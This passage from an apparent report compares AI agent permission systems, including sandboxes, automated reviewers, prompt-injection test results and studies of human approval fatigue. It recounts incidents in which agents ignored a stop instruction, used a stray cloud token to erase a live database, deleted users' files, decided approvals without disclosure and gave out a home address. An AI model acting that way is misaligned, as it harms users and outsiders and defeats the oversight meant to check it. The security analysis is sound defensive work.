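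By contrast, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. The sandbox blocks network access and limits writing to the workspace, meaning the project folder and some temporary folders. Within those limits, Codex edits files and runs commands without asking. It needs the user's approval to write elsewhere or use the network. The operating system enforces the limits on macOS and Linux, and OpenAI has built a version for Windows. In November, OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described file and network limits on all three systems.

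Even within the workspace, Codex cannot change the folder where Git, the usual version control software, stores a project's history, so earlier saved versions should survive a bad edit. If a project has no version control, OpenAI recommends read-only mode. Codex's web search uses a stored index by default instead of live pages, so it is less likely to encounter a newly planted instruction.

The sandbox does not restrict connected apps, which act on outside accounts. For these, Codex relies partly on labels from the app's developer. OpenAI requires approval for any action labeled destructive, but a destructive action with a missing or wrong label could go through unnoticed.

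Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, replaces the user's approval with a second model's. Codex still works inside the sandbox. To act outside it, Codex sends a request to the second model, which evaluates the request based on what the user asked for and what harm the action could do. Approved actions run outside the sandbox. If the request is refused, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," because the sandbox stays the same.

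According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its page on permissions, Codex and local work in the ChatGPT desktop app start in "Ask for approval" mode, so users have to choose Auto-review. Desktop app users must enable Auto-review or Full access in the settings before either appears in the permissions menu.

Auto-review rarely has to act, according to data from Trębacz and colleagues. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under the default setting, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720.

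Codex relies on the model's judgment only when a command needs to go outside the sandbox, while Claude Code's default setup relies on it for almost every shell command that does more than read. For example, an agent clearing out old files might get a path wrong and try to delete a folder of photographs outside the project. With Codex, the operating system blocks the deletion unless the user or Auto-review approves it, whereas Claude Code goes ahead with it unless the automated reviewer spots the error.

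Inside the project, Claude Code may offer more protection. If the wrong path points to a folder of unsaved work in the workspace, Codex's sandbox allows the deletion without sending it to Auto-review. Claude Code's reviewer does check the command, and its rules require it to block the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. A user could get both kinds of protection by turning on Claude Code's sandbox as well as auto mode.

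| Question | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, June–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the starting mode? | Auto mode | "Ask for approval" |
| What can it read without asking? | The working directory; it asks before its first read elsewhere | The workspace |
| What can it edit without asking? | The working directory, except protected files | The workspace, except protected folders |
| Which commands run without asking? | Read-only commands, those covered by a rule and those the reviewer allows | Routine commands inside the sandbox |
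| Is a sandbox on? | No | Yes |
| Is the network open? | Yes, for commands that a rule or the reviewer allows | No, until the user approves |
| What does the operating system enforce? | Only the limits on the user's own account | The limits on writing and network access |
| What depends on a model's judgment? | Most commands that change something or use the network | Nothing by default; requests to leave the sandbox if Auto-review is on |

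Both vendors reduced prompting in August. Codex had a setting called "untrusted," which required approval before every command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired it in the version released on 20 August, six days after Anthropic changed its default. Security teams had used the setting as a second check in case the sandbox was not enough.

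### Bypass mode and OpenClaw

Both products still offer a bypass mode. OpenAI's version, called Full access, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. It also switches web search to live pages by default, so the agent reads more unfiltered text while those protections are off.

In Claude Code, bypass mode removes the automated reviewer and nearly all permission prompts. A few remain, including the one for deleting a home folder, although users can now turn that one off too. Anthropic warns that this mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and tells people to use it only in isolated environments. The first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks. Claude Code saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions.

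OpenClaw starts with weaker protection than either product's default because, as Pirch and colleagues found, its file checks are not separated from the code that handles incoming text. OpenAI has described securing persistent agents like OpenClaw inside the company with Codex's sandbox, Auto-review, separate identities for agents and monitoring. OpenAI added these protections itself, so a person who installs OpenClaw at home does not get them.

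### How well the automated reviewers resist attacks

Anthropic published two outside tests when it announced the new default. In the first, a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and measured how many the automated reviewer missed. The attacks came from three datasets, covering general failures, data theft and other safety threats.

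Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project and where data was going. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

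The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so it could make the reviewer look better than it is. The results on the unseen set suggest that this effect is small. If the old reviewer had missed 12% of the unseen attacks, halving that would leave 6%, and the newly missed attacks would add almost 2 points, for a total just under 8%. Anthropic points out that the attacks were deliberately hard and that 7% is not an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use.

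For the second test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, for a total of 720 attempts per model and setting. An attempt succeeded if it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user. Trajectory Labs did not share the scenarios with Anthropic and had developed them against an older Claude model that was not in the comparison.

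| Agent and model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The comparison is better evidence about the models than about auto mode, because Claude resisted nearly every attack even in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to improve. Auto-review had more attacks to stop. It cut the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, or by roughly 70%, but more than one attempt in twenty still succeeded.

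The finding of zero successes also calls for caution, because ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent attacks. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 4% of attacks working.

Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so they ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions that users would normally have. Their absence matters most for Codex, since Anthropic reports that OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks than the overall comparison might suggest to someone who mainly writes code.

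OpenAI's earlier tests of Auto-review gave better results. Trębacz and colleagues found that it refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases in three serious categories, and 90.2% when the tests also included deletion and data tampering. They judged that most of the additional actions it missed were not serious enough to block. It also refused 90.3% of cases in which the agent went too far without any attacker, for example by weakening security settings. These tests measured only whether the reviewer refused bad actions it was shown, whereas Trajectory Labs tested the whole agent, including any harmful action that never reached the reviewer.

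Trębacz and colleagues add that human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They do not expect this kind of system to ever offer firm guarantees.

Both products have changed since the Trajectory Labs comparison, which used the versions available on 17 July (Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5). When Anthropic published the results three weeks later, it noted that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review that could change the results. GitHub user lasertiger has since reported a problem with Codex 0.166.0 running a GPT-6 model (*Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*), and Anthropic's documentation now covers features that require Claude Code 2.1.311.

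## Do users know what they have allowed, and do they catch dangerous requests?

A user can be wrong about an agent's permissions because the settings are unclear or do not work as labeled. Approval prompts give the user a last chance to stop a bad action, but Claude Code users approve 97% of them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, people refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

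### Settings that did not work as labeled

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) of the University of Washington inspected five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI between late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent with a new account in a clean browser or virtual machine and gave it limited access, such as to a single folder or a Gmail account created for the test. They tried tasks under each permission setting, starting a fresh session each time, then withdrew the access to see whether the agent could still use it.

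The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow," "Blocked" and "Needs approval." Under "Needs approval," Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. In the browser's log, Claude had tagged the request as needing no approval, but an ordinary user would have seen only a new draft in the mailbox. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence, but Michael and Roesner also concluded that a model was deciding some approvals without telling the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

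They reproduced the fault at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, and they do not report Claude sending an email this way. But the user had chosen a setting that appeared to require approval and did not reliably do so.

Once users had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw that permission inside the app. New sessions started without it, but old ones stayed in the app's history and kept it, even though Cowork's on-screen warning indicated that starting a new task would end it. The only permanent remedies Michael and Roesner found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling Cowork.

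ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. It could open Gmail there without asking, although ordinary ChatGPT needed approval for the same kind of action. OpenAI's help page describes confirmations for high-impact actions in agent mode, but Michael and Roesner found no opportunity to approve or deny anything. Codex had a visible setting for Auto-review, but it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not have a model review file edits while personally approving emails.

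Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed several of these controls. Most Claude apps have moved to auto mode, in which a disclosed automated check does what Claude was doing in June without announcing it. Ordinary ChatGPT used to ask before every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve actions in advance. By September, it skipped the prompt for low-risk actions by default. Dots have an "Always ask" setting for new websites, which agent mode's browser lacked. Michael and Roesner do not record a fix for the Claude draft or for Cowork's lasting folder access.

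### Access that is easier to widen than to narrow

Zhang and Wang reviewed 18 commercial web agents for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to Michael and Roesner's summary of the review, permission settings were too coarse, and options for withdrawing access were missing or deceptive. Zhang and Wang also found a gap between what users authorized in an interaction and what the system then put into effect. Cowork's folder permission has a similar gap, because a user may think they are consenting to one task, while the app keeps the permission for as long as the session exists.

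*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), a review from the University of California, Los Angeles, covered more products in less depth. Of the 21 agent systems it examined as of April 2026, 15 used approval prompts and 16 let people limit the tools, files or networks an agent could reach. The review drew on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. These sources show which controls vendors offer, but would not have revealed when a control doesn't work as described, like Claude's "Needs approval."

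Wang and colleagues found that an agent's access usually only widens. Each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent may do, and hardly any product shows users how much they have added. The only products they name as supporting any narrowing are Cursor, through its administrator settings, and OpenClaw, though they also mention that Claude Code users can edit their settings by hand. They think people rarely reduce access after expanding it.

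Ordinary users also tend to get the weakest kind of rule. Developers and administrators can write rules that separate software enforces, while end users more often write plain-language instructions in a file that the agent reads. Someone who writes "never touch my photos" in such a file may believe they have blocked the agent's access to the photos, when they have only asked it not to touch them.

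Wang and colleagues also wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That conclusion was out of date four months later, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default.

### What developers say they do

Software developers should be among the best-informed users of agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did. But almost half the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described only partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues caution that people usually overrate their own understanding.

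Confidence in the agents themselves was lower. Of the survey respondents, 62.6% said they had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 respondents about permissions, excluding the eight who said they had never noticed a permission request from an agent. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so these groups may overlap.

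The interviews suggest why users pay less attention to permission requests. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something," which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests. Careful reading can be reasonable in some settings and approving by default in others, and several interviewees were less vigilant because their agent was working inside a sandbox.

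More than half of respondents said they would never give an agent administrator access to the machine, 61.7% ruled out access to sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out access to email or other personal information. But a developer who would refuse a request for stored passwords may already have left them where any command the agent runs outside a sandbox can read them.

Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. That preference makes sense as protection against deletion, but less as protection against leaks like the stolen password reset code in OpenAI's example.

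Many respondents (73.9%) also relied on reviewing the agent's changes by hand afterward. This works well for code in version control, where a developer can reverse a bad edit, but a later review cannot undo a sent email or a leaked password.

The survey is limited evidence of how users behave. Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, Reddit and social networks, so people interested in agents were probably more likely to respond. Respondents may also have overstated how carefully they read prompts.

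### What Claude Code users approve

Usage data are less encouraging. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting a task.

People who approve 97% of prompts are not necessarily careless. If 999 of every 1,000 prompts are safe, an ideal reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and a 3% refusal rate would look overcautious. The figure for plans suggests that users engage more with a decision about the whole task than with individual commands, but it doesn't show that they spot danger better when reading a plan. They may reject a plan because it is too long, solves the wrong problem or uses a tool they dislike.

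As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as one for `python`. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Nearly half of active users had effectively switched off prompts for shell commands in the first case, and about a quarter in the second. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

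Across all users, 62% had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. So when Anthropic replaced Manual mode with auto mode as the default, many affected users were already not reviewing every command.

### A test with one dangerous command

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

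The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures in this table.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
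| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the people or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. Another 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, or how many testers saw it late. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest, part of the decline reflects who they were rather than fatigue.

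With more than a thousand testers, the overall result has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way and is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how well the result describes people at work on their own computers.

The testers were in a paid session in a borrowed environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to stop a dangerous command than someone whose own files it would erase. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. The first effect seems likely to be larger, so 13.6% may underestimate how often people catch a danger to their own work, although it would have to be a severe underestimate to close the gap with 89%.

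Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It chose the task and decided what counted as clearly dangerous. More importantly, it gave no false-alarm rate for the automated reviewer. A reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

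### Poor reviewers or poor prompts

The test measured a person and a prompt together. A better prompt might have produced a better reviewer.

Claude Code's permission prompts for shell commands normally show the raw command. Wang and colleagues point out that products give users the least help with such commands. File edits often come with a preview of the changes, while a command may appear as a single line with no explanation of its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few cases involving both. One prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, from which even a careful reader could not tell what the script would do.

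People did much better in a study that described each action in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

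One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. The unrequested action they allowed most often was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. They blocked about two-thirds of the other unrequested actions. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read recent bank transactions.

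The difference between 13.6% and 59.6% shouldn't be credited to the wording alone. Yan's participants saw a questionable action in more than a third of their prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session, after a run of ordinary requests. People find rare events harder to spot. Yan had also asked participants beforehand about their preferences for similar actions, which may have made them more alert, and no real money or data was at stake.

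Neither study ran a fair comparison, which would give two groups the same rare dangerous command, one as raw text and the other with a plain description of what it would destroy. Without one, the evidence supports the claim that people are poor at reviewing Claude Code's existing prompts, but not that they cannot review dangerous actions.

Plain descriptions of an agent's actions can also mislead users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to win a reviewer's approval. A raw command is hard to read, but it shows what will run. If a compromised agent writes the description, the user may carefully approve one action while the agent takes another.

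### Ten dangerous commands among 10,000

Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 requests are dangerous. The real proportion is unknown and surely varies between users, but with this assumption we can use Anthropic's rates to compare roughly how many dangerous commands each kind of review would let through.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands let through | Safe requests refused |
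|---|---|---|---|
| People, at the overall rate of 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 | About 299, if they refuse 3% of all requests |
| People early in a session, at 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 | Unknown |
| People after 50 or more prompts, at 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 | Unknown |
| Automated reviewer, at 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 | 10, 100 or 500, if it wrongly blocks 0.1%, 1% or 5% |

The first row combines the catch rate from the test with the 3% refusal rate from real use. On those figures, only about one refusal in 220 would stop something dangerous. Users may have good reasons for the other refusals, such as an agent taking the wrong approach, but those refusals would not protect them from serious harm.

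Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would see a dangerous one every 20 working days on average. At the overall rate, that person would approve one roughly every 23 working days. The automated reviewer, checking the same number of requests, would let a dangerous request through about every 180 working days, or less than twice a year.

Whether people would tolerate the automated reviewer depends mostly on its false-alarm rate. About half of its blocks would be correct at a rate of 0.1%, but fewer than one in 50 would be at 5%. A wrong block burdens the user less than a needless prompt if Claude finds another way to do the task. But frequent wrong blocks could drive users back to bypass mode, where no reviewer would check any of the 10 commands.

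Auto mode may also change the number of requests. Anthropic says it lets Claude work longer without interruption, and that business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. More work creates more chances for harm, but on the test's figures, an agent would have to generate almost eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through as many as manual review does.

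All of this depends on real dangerous commands resembling the test commands, which Anthropic chose to be obvious. People and the automated reviewer might both miss subtle commands more often. The numbers also make manual review look better than it is in one respect, because they are calculated as if the user sees every request. A user with a broad rule allowing `python` would not see many of them.

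### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyze their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

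At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison used real projects, so it avoids the main weakness of the experiment, but it has others. Auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have worked on different projects or taken more care over backups and permissions. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions, and a model judged the harm.

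The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions from the same amount of work, but Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs triggered more minor alerts. The harmful share would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, despite equal harm. Manual sessions could instead be the ones flagged more often for minor problems, in which case the percentages would understate auto mode's advantage. A better test would assign users to the two modes at random and count harm per task.

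The flagged sessions and the experiment both suggest that auto mode reduces harm compared with manual review as people actually practice it. Because they have different weaknesses, their agreement makes this conclusion more likely. Neither compares auto mode with a sandbox or with a few well-designed prompts for serious actions.

### Prompt fatigue before and after agents

People were ignoring permission requests long before AI agents. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied whether Android users noticed and understood the permissions that apps requested. Salerno and colleagues cite the study as evidence that users have limited attention and comprehension, along with research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see more of the same kind.

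Smartphones have mostly moved from asking for permission when a user installs an app to asking when the app needs something. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that this works because a running app usually needs only a few things, such as the camera or the user's location. An agent may need many pieces of data for a single request, so asking about each one when it is needed would interrupt the user too often.

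In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan argues that a system that sends a person 500 decisions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, though most people would say the opposite. Turan's reason is that each routine decision uses up some of the attention that a dangerous one would need, so the safest number of prompts is lower than the maximum.

Anthropic's test gives this argument some support, since testers caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as they did late. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early on they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might keep people as attentive as they are at the start of a session, but would not make the commands easier to understand.

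In their responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both named user fatigue as a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Microsoft argued in its response that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a person. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by sending so many requests that the user stops reading them.

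Browser warnings are a more hopeful precedent. Wang and colleagues describe how more people heeded them after designers simplified the language, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic.

### When people grant less

Some evidence suggests that people become more cautious when an agent makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with other tools. For each type of data, participants could allow sharing once or always, or refuse it once or always. Five of the 20 scenarios included data that the task did not need.

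The proportion of participants who chose "always share" at least once was 82.8% in scenarios without unneeded data and 74.4% in scenarios with it. For "never share," the proportion rose from 68% to 78.8%. Participants saw fewer scenarios with unneeded data, which could explain the drop in "always share" but not the rise in "never share," so the caution seems genuine. However, the study compared requests with and without a mistake and did not follow people before and after an agent had harmed them.

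That caution depended on noticing the mistake. When participants wrongly believed that unneeded data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Even when they recognized it as unnecessary, they shared it in more than a third of cases. No participant made the right choice for every item, and they shared too much far more often than too little. They were more protective of obviously sensitive data, such as a child's name or a Social Security number, sometimes even when the task required it.

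Deciding in advance helped less than one might expect. In Yan's study, another group of 35 people set a standing rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later and did not assign them at random, but found a similar gap in overall blocking among those who were randomly assigned.

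For a third group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46.1% of them.

Yan then asked all the participants how much control they felt they had. The three groups gave similarly high ratings, although those who wrote their own rules had let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 40% for those who answered every prompt.

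## What harm have agents done with access they were given, and who bore the loss?

In the best-known incidents of 2026, AI agents deleted email, lecture notes, project files and a company's database, and one agent told a stranger where its user lived. Users bore most of the losses, outsiders bore some, and no vendor is known to have paid compensation. In at least three cases the agent took the harmful step without an approval prompt, so the user could not have prevented it by reading prompts more carefully.

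### Deleted email and files

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had run OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. On 23 February 2026 she ran it on her real inbox. As SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway and kept going when Yue used her phone to tell it to stop. She had to run to her Mac mini to end it.

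The size of the real inbox probably caused the problem. OpenClaw seems to have condensed the conversation to fit all the mail into the model's working memory, and lost Yue's condition in the process. Claude Code can lose an instruction such as "don't push" in the same way. A trial on a small inbox would not reveal the problem, because the memory would not fill up.

When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. Her question had just restated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence that the rule was still in the agent's memory.

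Yue's OpenClaw agent needed only read access to suggest which emails to delete. With a read-only connection, the mail provider would have blocked every deletion, even after the model lost its instructions. A stop command that worked from her phone would have saved some of the mail. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake." Because people run OpenClaw themselves, she had no vendor in the usual sense to turn to.

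William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes, according to *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (Tom's Hardware, 6 November). Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, and shared the story publicly as a warning.

Read-only access would not have worked here, because renumbering pages requires changing the document. Permission to edit but not delete would have helped only partly, since a program that can rewrite a file can also blank it. Giving Claude a copy and no access to the original would have been safer. Dropbox provided much the same protection afterward.

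The incident with the most deleted files is also the hardest to verify. On 25 September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described a Reddit post, since deleted, in which a developer said Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. At that rate, about 468 files a second, someone who noticed after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,600.

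The deleted files seem to have been inside the project folder. If so, a sandbox that confined Claude Code to that folder would not have prevented the deletion. Claude Code's automated reviewer is supposed to block such deletions, but the developer may have been using another mode, or a permission rule may have let the command skip review. The most dependable protection would have been a recent copy of the project that the agent could not change.

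### The PocketOS database

In late April, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before they reach customers. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it. It found a token for PocketOS's cloud account in a file unrelated to the task and used the token to delete a storage volume. This erased the live database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

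PocketOS had given the agent a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. But the rule was only text for the model to follow, and the token still allowed the agent to delete. Brinsa argues that the agent broke its written rules without ever exceeding its access. That is technically true, but nobody had given the agent the token for this task. It was in a file the agent could read.

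*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage at PocketOS lasted 30 hours. Jer Crane, the company's founder, said that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later. In the meantime, the car rental companies that depended on PocketOS had no access to customer records and bookings. These companies had not chosen the agent or set its permissions.

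Anthropic supplied only the model and did not operate Cursor, contrary to Mallett's description. Four companies therefore had some control over the outcome. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. The cloud provider could have required a second step before deleting a volume, or kept the backups elsewhere. Cursor could have blocked the command, and Anthropic could have trained a model less likely to improvise.

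A sandbox that blocked network access, as Codex's does by default, would have stopped the request to the cloud provider until someone approved it. A token that worked only in staging would have been a more reliable safeguard, because it would not have depended on anyone reading an approval prompt correctly.

### Muse and the keyboard sale

Muse, the personal agent that Meta announced on 8 September, runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Later that month, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup.

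The buyer came late at night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and did not know that anyone was coming. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Robb told Sataua that he had gone into it "like a guinea pig." He says a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse make the arrangement, but he expected to be asked again before a visit. His explanation fits SiliconANGLE's report that everything Muse does in the outside world passes through a component called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. Sentinel asks the user only if no existing policy authorizes the action.

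If permission to answer messages counts as such a policy, a message containing a home address could go out without a prompt. This would still have surprised Robb, even though Sentinel would have worked as designed. The fault would lie in treating "Is this still available?" and "Where do you live?" as the same kind of message.

Meta has not accepted that Muse went too far. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said that the company was looking into the case and that its investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked correctly for permission. On 28 September, Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that neither Singleton's reply nor Robb's screenshots settled whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

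Robb later told Muse not to agree to pickups without checking with him. If Muse keeps that instruction only as text in its conversation, it is the same kind of limit that failed for Yue. A fixed rule requiring approval before Muse shares an address or arranges a visit would be safer. Robb and the buyer made amends, but the buyer still knows where Robb lives.

### Three causes of harm

An agent can do harm by exceeding its instructions, following an outsider's instructions, or doing what the user asked when the user asked for too much. Limiting an agent's access helps more with some of these than others.

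Yue's agent, the PocketOS agent and Baude's agent all exceeded their instructions. Narrow access works well against this, because the harmful actions required permissions that the tasks didn't. Yue did not need an agent that could delete mail, and PocketOS did not need one that could erase its live database from the staging environment.

Manipulation by outsiders is harder to find in public reports about users' own agents, and nobody has attributed any of these incidents to an attacker. Techdirt's *Whoops* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, describes a case involving a company's agent, in which hackers claimed to have taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email addresses on them. The claims coincided with takeovers of the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

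The account owners had not connected an agent, so they had no agent permissions to restrict. Meta had given the chatbot the ability to change account details, and only Meta could have required proof of ownership first. With a user's own agent, narrower access would limit what an attacker could do, but some leaks would still be possible, such as the theft of a password reset code in OpenAI's example.

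A user asks for too much when the request or standing permission itself covers the harmful action. Robb's case may be an example, if the message setting did authorize Muse to arrange a pickup. Narrow access helps less here, because the user has granted, knowingly or not, the access the agent needs to cause the harm. A prompt that describes the consequence ("This will give the buyer your home address") gives the user a chance to reconsider.

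It is often unclear whether an agent exceeded a request or the request was too broad. SmarterArticles describes research led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University on coding agents that do more than their users ask. In its main example, a user asks Claude Code to clean up, and it deletes every file it finds, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The user would say the agent went too far, but the vendor might answer that "clean up" was a request to delete things.

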